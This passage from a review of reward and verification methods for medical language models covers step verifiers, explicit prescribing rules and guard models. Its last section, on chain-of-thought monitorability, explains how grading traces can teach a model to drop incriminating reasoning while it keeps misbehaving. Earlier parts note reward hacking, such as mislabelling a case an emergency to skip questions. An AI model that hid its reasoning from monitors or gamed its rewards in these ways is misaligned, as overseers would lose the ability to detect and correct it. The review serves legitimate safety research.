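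The trace imagined earlier for response B contains an invented finding, the claim that the woman is not pregnant and has no allergies. The verifier catches 86.4% of such steps. Response B could also come with a trace that goes straight from her symptoms to nitrofurantoin without mentioning pregnancy or allergies. That trace skips a prerequisite, and the verifier misses nearly half of these errors. Every sentence in such a trace may be true, so the verifier has to notice that something is missing.

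A verifier can also catch more errors simply by flagging more steps. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model with no training for this task, flagged 85.7% of the wrong steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones in the same traces. GPT-5.4 caught 79.0% of the wrong steps and accepted 74.3% of the correct ones. The trained verifier caught only 75.7% of the wrong steps, but it accepted 95.2% of the correct ones and raised a false alarm on only 2.0% of the clean traces. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter version caught 83.0% and raised a false alarm on 6.0% of the clean traces. If doctors must read every flagged trace, the larger version may be the better choice, while a developer who can discard good traces without much loss might prefer the smaller one.

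Two versions of the MedPRMBench paper report different accuracy gains from the verifier, mostly because they use different baselines. An early version reports gains of 3.2 to 6.7 points when the verifier helps choose among 64 answers, compared with a single answer. The current version reports gains of 0.24 to 1.10 points over a plain majority vote. The early version's results also show a small gain over voting. Meerkat's average accuracy on two exam sets was 63.1% with one answer, 69.1% with a plain vote and 69.8% with the verifier's help, so voting accounted for 6.0 of the 6.7 points. Across all three policies in that version, the verifier added an average of 0.5 to 0.9 points beyond voting.

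The gain also varies with the policy. In the current version, it was largest for UltraMedical, another medical model, on MedQA, and Wu and colleagues report that this gain stayed statistically significant after correction for testing six combinations of policy and exam. The verifier's scores work better as weights in a vote than for picking a single answer. When the verifier picked the best trace by itself, it did worse than plain voting in five of the six combinations.

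### Notes and records without an answer key

Much clinical writing has no single correct answer for an outcome check to compare with. When a program listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, for example, many different notes would be acceptable. Step verifiers look especially attractive here because a sentence in a note can be wrong even if no reference note exists.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, built a step-by-step verifier for the part of the note that sets out the patient's problems and the plan for each. Physicians on the team defined each problem's title, and each sentence under it, as a step. Extra steps at the end of each problem and of the note record whether anything is missing, because otherwise the verifier could favour short notes that leave things out. The researchers swapped false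 statements, made-up details and vague sentences written by Gemini 1.5 Pro into good notes. They also deleted some steps and replaced some correct sentences with paraphrases, which gave the verifier examples of altered text that was still right.

The verifier judged notes that a different model had written from 80 consultations. It picked the clean note over corrupted ones in 79 of 80 cases (98.8%), compared with 93.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers also gave it sets of three notes for which physicians had already chosen a favourite. It agreed with the physicians in 56.2% of cases, where chance would give 33%. Gemini agreed in 50.0%, which is five fewer of the 80 cases.

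*EviGen* (Li, Burre et al., 2026) used the same approach to flag doubtful steps for a clinician. The system predicts an outcome, such as whether a young child will later be diagnosed with ADHD, from years of health records of up to 100,000 tokens. It first selects the passages that contribute most to the prediction. A language model then writes a rationale and must support each factor with an exact quotation from the record. After a text-matching program confirms that the quotation exists, a step verifier trained on errors inserted by GPT-4o-mini checks for faulty reasoning and labels the likely type of error.

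EviGen made the rationales much more reliable. Li and colleagues ran 22 checks on each rationale for a prediction of death within a year, covering whether the quotations were real and whether the reasoning followed from them. With Llama 3.1 8B as the writer, 58.8% of the rationales passed all 22, compared with 13.7% when the model worked from passages found by ordinary search. But these checks measured evidence selection and forced quotation and didn't use the step verifier's flags, so they don't show how much the verifier contributed. Six of the seven medical students who reviewed the finished rationales preferred EviGen's to the alternatives, although they rated a plainer explanation easier to use. The students couldn't check the rationales against the records. Li and colleagues call the verifier imperfect and warn that a fluent, well-cited rationale can lead a reader to trust a wrong conclusion.

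### Whether inserted errors resemble real ones

The verifiers for notes, for EviGen and for MedPRMBench all learned from deliberately inserted errors, but in use they have to catch errors that models make unintentionally. Skill at catching the first kind may not carry over to the second, because a false sentence that a language model writes on request may have telltale wording that an unintended error lacks.

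Wu and colleagues tested for such signs by training a simple classifier, which uses only word frequencies, on isolated steps without the question or the rest of the trace. Given one correct and one corrupted step, matched for length and position, it ranked the corrupted one as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Inserted errors can therefore be partly detected from the wording of a single step.

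They also replaced each question with one about an unrelated patient and left the reasoning unchanged. Most of the reasoning then made no sense for the new patient, yet 96.7% of the verifier's judgements on individual steps stayed the same. For steps where the original error was a missed danger, the figure was 92.7%. Wu and colleagues treat these figures as a measure of sensitivity, not accuracy, because the old labels no longer apply to the new patient. The result is still worrying for medicine, because whether nitrofurantoin is safe depends on who is taking it, and a verifier whose judgements hardly change with the patient can't be checking that very carefully.

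Wu and colleagues report that their verifier caught a larger share of the inserted errors in reasoning by doctors (81.3%) than in reasoning by language models (69.1%). They take this as evidence that it isn't just spotting damaged machine text. But a machine-written error might also stand out more among a doctor's sentences, which would explain the same result.

Results on clinical notes suggest that verifiers can be almost equally good at finding the clean note but differ in how often they pick the one physicians prefer. Two of the verifier variants that Wang and colleagues trained found the clean note in 97.5% and 98.8% of cases, but matched the physicians' favourite in 43.8% and 56.2%. A physician may prefer a note for its brevity or layout rather than its accuracy. When nine physicians compared notes that different variants had chosen from 2,000 candidates, variants with higher scores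 on either test had chosen better notes, though the preference test seemed to matter more.

A comparison between Med-PRM and the MedPRMBench verifier supports the same conclusion. Med-PRM learned from mistakes a model made on its own while answering exam questions. When Wu and colleagues tested it on their inserted errors, it caught 83.8% of them but raised so many false alarms that its overall score was 56.1, compared with 86.6 for their own verifier. Those figures imply that it accepted only about 40% of the correct steps in the corrupted traces. Yet on MedQA, with UltraMedical as the policy, Med-PRM added 4.2 points to plain voting and the MedPRMBench verifier added 1.1. A developer who chose a verifier by its score on inserted errors would have chosen the less useful one here. The type of error may not fully explain the difference, because Med-PRM also trained on more MedQA questions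 and read retrieved documents.

### Long answers and repeated evidence

The most serious objection to verifiers that use retrieval is that they may retrieve too little evidence to check a long reply. An exam question has a short trace and usually depends on one or two facts, but a real reply to a patient might make twenty separate claims about drugs, doses, warning signs and follow-up. Med-PRM searches once for the whole trace and reads about 3,000 tokens of documents, which would leave roughly 150 tokens of evidence per claim. If the search misses the passage that supports a true claim, the verifier must either reject the claim or accept it from memory, without support from the documents. Yun and colleagues also trained it only on traces of nine steps or fewer.

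False alarms also accumulate with length. The clean traces in MedPRMBench average 8.4 steps, and 2.0% of them set off at least one false alarm. If each step carries the same independent risk, about 11% of clean 50-step answers would set one off. For the smaller verifier, the rate would rise from 6.0% to about 31%. Scoring a trace by its lowest step score makes this worse, because a long and careful answer has more chances of containing a step that the verifier wrongly marks down. Wang and colleagues multiply the scores of all the steps, which has the same effect. If every step scores 0.95, a 20-step trace scores 0.36 and a five-step trace scores 0.77. Their completeness steps are meant to offset this bias toward short notes.

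Retrieval can also make weak evidence look strong. A single medical trial often leads to a main report, a later follow-up and an analysis of one group of patients, and then to a review and a textbook chapter that cite all three. A verifier that finds five such passages in favour of a claim may count one trial as five pieces of evidence. If each passage were independent and doubled the odds that the claim is true, together they would multiply the odds by 32, but five accounts of one trial should do little more than double them. Med-PRM ranks documents by their relevance to the query, which doesn't show whether two documents describe the same trial. The verifier can't learn the difference from its training labels either, because a 1 or a 0 for each step doesn't record where the support came from. Yun and colleagues didn't measure how often this misleads the verifier, so the objection is based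 on Med-PRM's design, not on observed errors.

Another weakness of the labels is that Gemini saw the correct answer while judging the steps and was instructed to give a 0 to any explanation that didn't match it. Seeing the answer helps Gemini find where a wrong solution went astray, but it makes the process labels depend partly on an outcome check. For example, a trace that reaches nitrofurantoin without mentioning pregnancy still matches the answer key if the correct answer is nitrofurantoin.

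Repeated searching, as in Med-TIV, addresses the problem of checking a long answer against one small set of documents, because the verifier can look up a claim when it reaches it. A written critique also lets a doctor see which sources the verifier relied on, and perhaps notice that they all describe one trial. But Med-TIV's reward depends only on the verdict, so nothing in its training encourages the verifier to trace evidence to its origin.

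Wu and colleagues tested whether training data affected how often the verifier missed omissions. Removing training examples of missed dangers lowered its detection of those errors by 20.2 points more than removing the same number of similar examples of other kinds. The difference was 7.4 points for skipped prerequisites. More examples of these errors should therefore help, though they would also add some false alarms. Keeping the examples raised the false alarm rate on clean traces by 1.6 points for missed dangers and 1.3 for skipped prerequisites. Without physicians' corrections to the training data, the verifier's error detection fell by 6.6 points and its false alarm rate on clean traces rose by 3.5 points. Wu and colleagues also want developers to report detection and false alarms for each type of error, since a single average hides the types a verifier handles poorly.

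Li and colleagues make a more modest claim for their verifier, which only directs a clinician's attention and leaves the decision to the clinician. A wrong flag wastes a minute of reading. A missed error is worse, because the clinician may be reassured when there is no flag. Skipped prerequisites are the errors that the MedPRMBench verifier misses most. For the woman with burning urination, the prerequisites are four questions known in advance, so a short program could check the consultation log for them without a trained model.

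## The case for explicit rules, such as consultation before prescription

Medicine already has many explicit rules about which facts a prescriber needs, which test comes before which treatment, and when to refer a patient. Supporters of explicit rules want a program to check that these rules are followed wherever they exist. The program gives the same verdict on the same consultation log every time, and persuasive wording in the reply doesn't affect it. The trained verifier in MedPRMBench, by contrast, missed nearly half of the skipped prerequisites. When NHS England adds a reason not to supply nitrofurantoin, the developer can add a line of code instead of relabelling training data. A doctor who disputes a verdict can read the rule that produced it.

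### Writing the rule down

A precedence rule requires one clinical act to be complete before another begins. Before prescribing a drug, for example, the model must ask the patient for any required fact that is not in the record and receive an answer.

To turn this into code, let R(d) be the list of facts required for drug d. For the woman with burning urination, R(nitrofurantoin) contains pregnancy, allergy, fever and kidney disease. The program reads the log in order of time. A prescription of d at time t passes if every fact f in R(d) meets one of two conditions:

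- f is in the record before t; or
- the model asks about f at time s and the patient answers at time u, with s < u < t.

The rule doesn't require the model to prescribe anything, so a model that turns every patient away never breaks it. The rule also doesn't check which drug the model prescribes, so Response C, which asks all four questions and then prescribes amoxicillin, passes.

| Case | What the log contains | Verdict |
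|---|---|---|
| Ask, then prescribe | Four questions, four answers, nitrofurantoin | Pass |
| Prescribe, then ask | Nitrofurantoin, four questions, four answers | Fail |
| Fact already in the record | An allergy entry, three questions, three answers, nitrofurantoin | Pass |
| Adrenaline for anaphylaxis | Adrenaline at once, no questions | Fail, wrongly |
| Single-turn request | One message from the patient, one reply that prescribes | Fail |

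A model that prescribes first and asks afterwards fails even if the replies are reassuring, because if the woman had been pregnant, she could have taken a capsule before anyone found out. A program that only counted questions would not detect this failure.

Facts in the record need an expiry date. Last year's allergy entry is probably still useful, but last year's negative pregnancy test doesn't show whether the patient is pregnant now. A clinician has to decide how long each fact stays valid.

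Anaphylaxis is a severe allergic reaction that can kill within minutes, and delaying adrenaline is more dangerous than almost anything a question could reveal. It is safer to attach the exception to the drug, leaving R(adrenaline) empty for every patient. Leaving it empty only when the patient has anaphylaxis would require the program to make a diagnosis, which it can't do. A general exception for emergencies would allow reward hacking, since a policy could learn to call an awkward case an emergency and skip the questions. If the exception applies only to adrenaline, a model that prescribes nitrofurantoin gains nothing by calling a bladder infection an emergency.

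Many training prompts consist of one message and one reply. The patient can't answer any questions before the reply, so every reply that prescribes fails the rule. A model can still pass by asking its questions and stopping there. It could also explain that nitrofurantoin is a usual choice for women who aren't pregnant and have healthy kidneys, but the developer has to decide whether that counts as prescribing. A program that flags any mention of a drug penalizes useful information, but one that flags only signed orders lets a chatbot tell the woman exactly what to take.

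### Order in the trace and order in the consultation

If the trace imagined earlier for response B also ruled out fever and kidney disease, every check would come before the prescription. A program that reads the trace would then pass it, even though the findings are invented and the log contains no questions.

Conversely, a trace can name a drug first even though the model consults before prescribing. It might begin with "probably a bladder infection, so nitrofurantoin unless something rules it out", after which the model asks its four questions, waits for the answers and prescribes. Many good doctors think of a likely drug before they ask their questions.

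The rule should therefore apply to the log, and the clinic's software, not the model, should write the log. The software also has to record who wrote each message, because a language model can produce a patient's reply as easily as its own question.

### Where the rule comes from

The duty to evaluate a patient before prescribing is older than language models. In the United States, the Ryan Haight Act of 2008 is named after a teenager who died after taking an opioid painkiller he bought online. It normally requires at least one in-person evaluation before a doctor prescribes a controlled drug, such as an opioid or a stimulant, over the internet. Temporary federal waivers, renewed repeatedly since 2020 and covering 2026, let doctors prescribe these drugs after a remote consultation. Nitrofurantoin isn't a controlled drug, so the Act doesn't apply to the woman's case. State laws and licensing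 boards set the standard instead, and many of them don't accept an online questionnaire alone as an evaluation.

China's rules are stricter. Its 2018 rules limit online care to follow-up visits for common and chronic diseases, and the doctor must have records of an existing diagnosis before prescribing. Supervision rules from 2022 require the doctor to write the prescription personally and forbid AI to generate it automatically. Under these rules, a model could not treat a first bladder infection even if it asked all four questions.

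In a 2026 pilot in Utah, an AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs used to treat chronic conditions, with staged review by physicians. Renewals suit the precedence rule well because the diagnosis and the earlier prescription are already in the record. A first prescription is harder to check because the record may not contain a diagnosis for the program to rely on.

### Rewarding a written procedure step by step

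Explicit rules can also supply the reward in training. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) did this with Verifiable Process Reward Models, which replace the trained step verifier with exact matching. They chose a task with a fixed procedure, judging the risk of bias in clinical trials before combining them in a systematic review. Risk of bias is the chance that the way a trial was run distorted its result. To assess randomisation, the model answers four questions: whether the report describes how the researchers assigned patients to groups, whether the method was random, whether anyone could have predicted the next assignment, and whether the groups differed at the start. A short program turns the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk.

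A rollout earned credit at each step for naming the right step and for answering it correctly, and more credit if the final risk level was right:

reward = sum over steps of (w₁ × right step + w₂ × right answer) + right final level

The weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed in advance. Pronesti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,400 examples, each with the full text of a trial report, using GRPO with 16 rollouts at a time. The table shows macro-F1, which averages F1 over the three risk levels, on a scale of 0 to 100.

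| Training | Cochrane reviews, main test | Cochrane reviews, second test | Other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 34.1 | 34.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 70.2 | 58.0 | 45.1 |
| Outcome and step rewards | 76.7 | 58.5 | 47.2 |

Step rewards added 6.5 points on the main test but only 0.5 and 2.1 on the other two. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the outcome reward. Step rewards alone raised the main test score only to 35.3. This is surprising, because a model that answers the four questions correctly has everything it needs to work out the risk level.

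In another comparison, the researchers combined the outcome reward with credit for following the right steps, whatever the answers, and the score rose from 70.2 to 71.8. When they checked the answers as well, it rose to 76.7. Consultation before prescription is also a rule about which steps happen and in what order, so it may teach little unless the program also checks what the model does with the replies.

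The program matches answers exactly, but another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the reference answers for each step after seeing the correct final level, much as Gemini did for Med-PRM. Two master's students checked 20 of these examples and found 96.7% of the answers correct. This result is reassuring, but the sample is small, and any bias in Llama's answers carries over to the reward.

Trained verifiers did much worse in the same experiment. The policy reached 56.1 on the main test when the outcome reward was combined with step scores from a general language model, and 53.4 when the step scores came from Med-PRM. Both are below the 70.2 it reached with the outcome reward alone, although the paper describes them as substantial improvements over that baseline. This was a hard test for Med-PRM, which learned from exam questions and had no training in judging trials, but the result still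 shows that an unsuitable process reward can be worse than none.

The randomisation program also has a flaw. If someone could have predicted the assignments, it returns moderate risk without checking whether the groups differed at the start. If nobody could have predicted them, it returns high risk when the groups differed. A trial with both problems can therefore get a better rating than a trial with only one. The program makes this mistake consistently, but anyone who reads its dozen or so lines can find and fix it.

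Pronesti and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, provided that correct reasoning earns more. If a share p of rollouts reason correctly, with average rewards of μ₁ for correct and μ₀ for incorrect rollouts and a standard deviation of σ, then in a large group:

average advantage of a correct rollout = (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ

The result depends only on the gap μ₁ − μ₀, which is zero between responses A and C under the precedence rule alone.

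The trained model's final risk level agreed with its own step answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for Llama 3.1 405B without this training. The final level was correct in 87.9% of cases and both correct and consistent with the step answers in 75.0%, so in about 13% of cases the model reached the right level even though its step answers implied a different one. A developer could remove the inconsistency by having a program calculate the level from the model's answers.

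### Rules that apply only when a model answers

VerClin applies guidelines when a patient's case arrives, without changing the model's training. Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, used a language model to translate each guideline into conditions joined by ALL, ANY and NOT, with a separate list of exclusions. A second translation step turns the patient's conversation into individual facts, each with its subject, its timing and the words that support it. A program then gives every condition one of four values: entailed, contradicted, both or unknown.

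The fourth value, unknown, matters most for prescribing. The woman's message doesn't mention pregnancy, so "pregnant" is unknown, not false. A guideline might recommend nitrofurantoin when ALL of "burning urination" and "NOT pregnant" hold. Her message entails the first condition, but the second is unknown. ALL requires every condition to be entailed, so the recommendation doesn't apply yet.

But the same guideline could list pregnancy as an exclusion instead. In VerClin, an exclusion blocks the guideline if it is entailed, but not if it is unknown. Burning urination alone would then trigger the recommendation without anyone asking about pregnancy. A language model chooses between these two translations, which a doctor would read as equivalent but which give opposite results.

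VerClin passes the matching guidelines to language models that act as specialists and reject any that don't suit the case. It sorts the accepted guidelines by a score, lowest first, that adds a priority rank (0 for critical to 3 for low), a match rank (0 for strong to 2 for weak) and 1. A critical guideline with a weak match scores 3 and comes before a low-priority guideline with a strong match, which scores 4. This helps prevent unlikely dangers from being overlooked. GPT-5.2 then writes the reply with the guidelines in its prompt, but no program checks whether the reply follows them.

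On HealthBench Hard, VerClin scored 50.4, compared with 45.7 for GPT-5.2 given the text of the five most relevant guidelines and 40.4 for GPT-5.2 with extra reasoning but no guidelines. On HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' conversations, VerClin scored 74.4 and GPT-5.2 with guideline text scored 69.9. The two tied at 90.5 on a third set. Fan and colleagues took the guidelines from material supplied with the benchmarks and corrected the translations using failures on the same benchmarks, so they describe the scores as fitted performance. The guideline text given to GPT-5.2 came from the same collection, which makes that comparison fairer than the one without guidelines.

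The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a guard model, which reads another model's answer and labels it Safe or Unsafe, giving a reason. One of its rules, R-MC-003, requires a medical examination and a physician's supervision for prescription drugs. In the report's example, a user with self-diagnosed high cholesterol asks for atorvastatin. The guard model outputs Safe with an ordinary prompt and Unsafe when the prompt includes the rule.

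A trained model, not a program, reads R-MC-003 and judges whether the answer breaks it. Part of the training for the guard's rule-handling component, though not for the model that talks to patients, used GRPO, with rewards for picking the rule that fits a case and for explaining a correct judgement. After this training, adding the relevant rules to the prompt raised average F1 by 2.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter version, 3.6 for the 9-billion and 1.2 for the 27-billion. Before it, the rules slightly lowered the scores of the two smaller versions, so a model may need training before a written rule helps it.

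The guard is much weaker on rules that depend on the individual patient. One test pairs the same consultation with two drugs, one of which is ruled out by a condition the patient has. The largest final version of MedGuard scored 63.1 on this test and 59.1 on a similar one for drug interactions, where guessing would score about 50. Training a guard by reinforcement also brings back reward hacking, and the guard can drift in a way that a fixed program can't. When the developers tried GRPO on a mixture of tasks, the guard drifted towards calling answers Safe, and the 4-billion-parameter version's score on interactions fell from 57.2 to 14.6.

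The three systems also treat missing facts differently.

| System | When the rules apply | What applies them | Effect of a missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Process Reward Models | Training | A program that matches steps to reference answers | A trial report that doesn't describe its randomisation gets moderate risk |
| VerClin | Before the model answers | A program, after a language model has translated the case | The condition is unknown, and an unknown exclusion doesn't block the guideline |
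| LingSante MedGuard | After the model answers | A trained model | The answer is Unsafe if the gap leaves a material safety concern |

MedGuard's treatment is the closest to the precedence rule, under which a missing fact blocks the prescription until somebody supplies it.

### Conflicting rules and facts lost in translation

R-MC-003 would reject response A because no physician examined the woman or supervised the prescription, yet pharmacists in England lawfully supply nitrofurantoin under NHS England's direction. NICE and the Scottish form also differ on kidney function, so a program that requires a test result will fail a consultation that a program based on the Scottish form will pass. Each program is consistent, but neither can determine which country the patient is in unless the developer adds that ability.

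Rules from a single country can also conflict. One test answer in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* advises doctors to delay reporting an infectious disease until the patient consents. The advice follows a general confidentiality rule, but the law can require a report without the patient's consent. The 4-billion-parameter MedGuard rejected the advice, while the model it was built from accepted it. A program would need this exception written into it, along with one for every other pair of rules that can conflict. VerClin's ordering doesn't settle such conflicts, because it puts the riskier matter first without deciding which instruction to follow.

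Translating free text into facts is a bigger problem for the claim that a program avoids a model's bias. If the woman answers the question about pregnancy with "I'm on the pill but I'm a bit late", something has to turn that sentence into a value the program can use. In VerClin, a language model does this for facts that the program can't resolve and that could change the result. When Fan and colleagues removed that step, the score on the clinicians' conversations fell from 74.2 to 65.6, below the 69.9 for simply retrieving guideline text. Removing the component that matches structured facts by their type raised the score by 0.5. On this benchmark, the parts that relied on a language model's judgement mattered more than the strictest formal part. However, the benchmark grades whole replies and doesn't measure how many unsafe prescriptions a rule would stop.

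A developer can avoid some of the translation from conversation into checkable records by making the model ask its questions through fixed buttons, so that the log records "asked: pregnancy" and "answer: no". The program can then check the sequence exactly, but the patient loses the chance to mention that her period is late.

### Questions asked for form's sake

A rule that rewards asking can produce a model that asks questions without learning anything useful. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) studied the "preformulation gap", the distance between a patient's vague first complaint and a problem that a clinician can act on. They wrote four cases that open with short, misspelled messages and tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on each. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had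 answered any questions. When a short instruction told the models to ask the most important questions first, none of the 12 replies included such early advice.

In one case, a diabetic patient who thinks they have food poisoning has skipped an insulin injection and may be developing ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. The researchers repeated this case with a simulated patient who gave medical facts only in reply to questions. Before the script made the patient mention the skipped insulin, diabetes came up in one of the three runs without the instruction to ask first and in none of the three runs with it. In those last three runs, the models asked questions first but still missed the most important fact. In another case, about calf pain that might be a blood clot, all six runs brought out the patient's long car journey. The numbers are tiny, with one run per combination,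 and Hua and colleagues present the study as a demonstration.

The result partly supports explicit rules. A rule that lists diabetes among the required facts for a vomiting patient would have failed five of those six runs, which a general instruction to ask first let through. But the rule would have to cover advice as well as prescriptions, because the models were recommending fluids and bland food.

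The instruction could also help with training, because a few sentences in the prompt made every model begin with questions, and GRPO could then reinforce that behavior.

A larger study also found that models can have good manners without asking useful questions. Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AIPatient Arena*, built simulated patients from the hospital records of 437 people and had 12 models question them for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 marked the consultations out of 5 against lists of common failures. The models averaged between 4.43 and 4.99 for questioning skill, which covers faults such as repeated or leading questions, but between 2.08 and 3.02 for how much of the relevant information they collected. GPT-5.5 had the best questioning score, yet it left out the patient's past medical history in 93% of cases. Across the 12 models, that figure ranged from 62% to 95%.

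When patients gave uncertain answers, the models failed to follow up in roughly 90% to 99% of cases. The precedence rule as written would miss this failure because "I'm not sure" is an answer, so a program that records only whether the patient replied would allow the prescription. The program would have to store the fact as unknown, as VerClin does, and keep blocking the drug until a test or a clearer reply establishes it.

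Even good information may not lead to better prescribing. Niu and colleagues selected 190 consultations where every model had gathered enough to support a diagnosis. Diagnosis scores were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher in these consultations than in the full set, but medication safety scores differed by only −0.02 to +0.08. The records came from intensive care, so the drugs were more complicated than an antibiotic for a bladder infection. The pattern still resembles response C, which collects every answer and then prescribes the wrong drug.

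A developer can respond by making the rules depend on the replies. If the woman says she is 39 weeks pregnant, the program rejects nitrofurantoin, and if she says she isn't pregnant and has no fever, it rejects amoxicillin prescribed without a urine culture. This is practical for a bladder infection because NICE has already listed the drugs and the conditions. But the program then checks the prescription as well as the questions, so it is partly an outcome check. Rules are harder to write for a patient who says only that they are throwing up, because nobody can list the required facts without some idea of what is wrong.

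## The case for keeping the reasoning trace out of the reward

A fourth group, mostly AI safety researchers rather than medical ones, agrees that the steps matter but opposes any reward that depends on the written reasoning. They want to use the trace for oversight, since a person or a monitoring program can read it and sometimes discover that a model guessed, cheated or relied on something it should have ignored. They argue that this works only if training doesn't reward the trace for looking good. If a verifier's score affects the reward, a model may learn to write reasoning that the verifier accepts without actually reasoning that way.

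### How scoring can spoil a trace

Suppose the clinic's model answers the woman with burning urination four times, each time prescribing nitrofurantoin without asking any questions. Two of the traces contain the sentence "most women who write this aren't pregnant, so I'll skip the questions". The other two contain only the reasoning that her symptoms suggest a bladder infection and that nitrofurantoin is a first-choice drug. An outcome check gives all four rollouts a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero, and a doctor who audits the traces will keep finding the shortcut in about half of them.

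Now the developers add a step verifier. It rejects the sentence about skipping the questions, because skipping them is bad practice, and passes the other two traces, because every statement in them is true. The process rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which GRPO converts to advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training makes that sentence rarer, but it can't make the model ask questions, because no rollout contained any. Eventually the doctor finds nothing wrong in the traces, even though patients are no safer.

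If the model had asked the questions in some rollouts, the verifier might have reinforced those rollouts too, as supporters of step verifiers hope. The risk is greatest when a verifier, like the one in MedPRMBench, detects bad reasons more reliably than missing ones.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported this kind of effect in general-purpose models in March 2025. A year later, OpenAI repeated the lesson in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, writing that rewarding traces for good behaviour could lead a model to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for the reasoning trace.)

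Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) set out this concern as a joint position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose many co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They point out that outcome rewards shape a trace only through its contribution to the final answer, so the model has no incentive to make the trace look respectable. They also expect the trace to contain useful information because in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which acts as working memory. A model therefore needs to write down its reasoning on hard tasks. On easy tasks it may only tend to do so, and training can remove that tendency much more easily.

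Korbak and colleagues also describe how training can put pressure on the trace even when no verifier reads it. If doctors see the trace and rate the whole reply, their ratings can train a reward model that favours replies with reassuring traces. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether developers should show traces to users, because visible traces could create pressure to train them directly to look safe and avoid legal and reputational trouble. They ask developers to measure monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect a particular problem such as intended harm, and to weigh it in training decisions, but they don't call for a ban on scoring traces. They accept that a developer might reasonably choose process supervision if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and reduced monitorability only slightly.

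### What the laboratories did in 2026

OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning traces during training, but in May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally broken it. A new automated scan found that graders had read the traces in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy because it expects that grading traces enough would eventually degrade them.

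In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with an early draft of OpenAI's report. OpenAI had shown that seeing the trace made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and that its own measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood objects that both tests could miss a rare effect. If a medical model wrote "I'll assume she isn't pregnant" in one consultation in 1,000, and the grader marked down only those consultations, the model could learn to drop the sentence while every average stayed almost the same.

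In a larger accident, a technical error at Anthropic exposed reasoning traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, as the company disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which draws on that disclosure, Redwood Research notes that Anthropic was not relying heavily on traces for its safety claims, but argues that simple checks would have caught the mistake. One is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward model receives. With 8% of episodes affected, all 100 would look clean only about once in 4,000 tries. Another is to change only the trace in a rollout and see whether the reward changes. A medical developer who intends to score only answers could run the same checks.

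Keeping traces out of the reward may not be enough to keep them monitorable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs: how much a model can work out without writing anything, and how far it can control what its trace looks like. Better pretraining and some changes of architecture increased how much models could work out unwritten, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over the trace. OpenAI expects traces to become harder to monitor as models scale. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were already weakening, some faster than they had expected.

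### How to test whether a trace is faithful

Researchers can't read a model's real reasons directly, so they experiment on the question and the trace. They might alter a fact in the question or add a hint, then check whether the answer changes and whether the trace mentions the cause. If a hint changes the answer but the trace never mentions the hint, the trace has left out something that mattered. They might also cut the trace short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same however they damage the trace, the model probably didn't need the trace to reach it.

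*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest medical test of this kind, covering 14 models, four sets of medical questions and 30 types of edit, 17 to the trace and 13 to the question. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide when asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model wrote a new trace that still discussed acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

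The researchers' main measure covers edits that swap the patient's age or sex, reverse a negation, or reverse the severity of a condition. It is the share of these edits after which the new trace doesn't mention the change and the answer stays the same. This share averaged 72.9% across the 11 models whose traces the researchers could read, and 74.3% when a language model judged the traces by meaning instead of looking for the changed word. Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers damaged the traces or asked the models to answer without reasoning first.

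The 72.9% needs careful reading because keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A model that took in the new age, correctly treated it as irrelevant and didn't mention it would count as a failure. The study provides much less evidence about edits that should change the answer, such as making the woman 39 weeks pregnant. It shows that a trace often fails to record which version of the patient the model was given, so a doctor reading one can't assume that it does.

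These results also weaken the case for keeping medical traces out of the reward. HuatuoGPT-o1's reward didn't depend on what its reasoning contained, yet the model kept its answer after the edit in 80% of cases. It had earlier learned to imitate GPT-4o's traces, so it isn't a clean example, but leaving a trace unscored clearly doesn't make it faithful. If models answer exam questions equally well without writing out their reasoning, these questions belong with the easy tasks, where Korbak and colleagues expect traces to be least dependable. Writing may still help some models, since long traces helped HuatuoGPT-o1 during its reinforcement learning. A long case with many visits and conflicting results would probably need written reasoning more than an exam question does.

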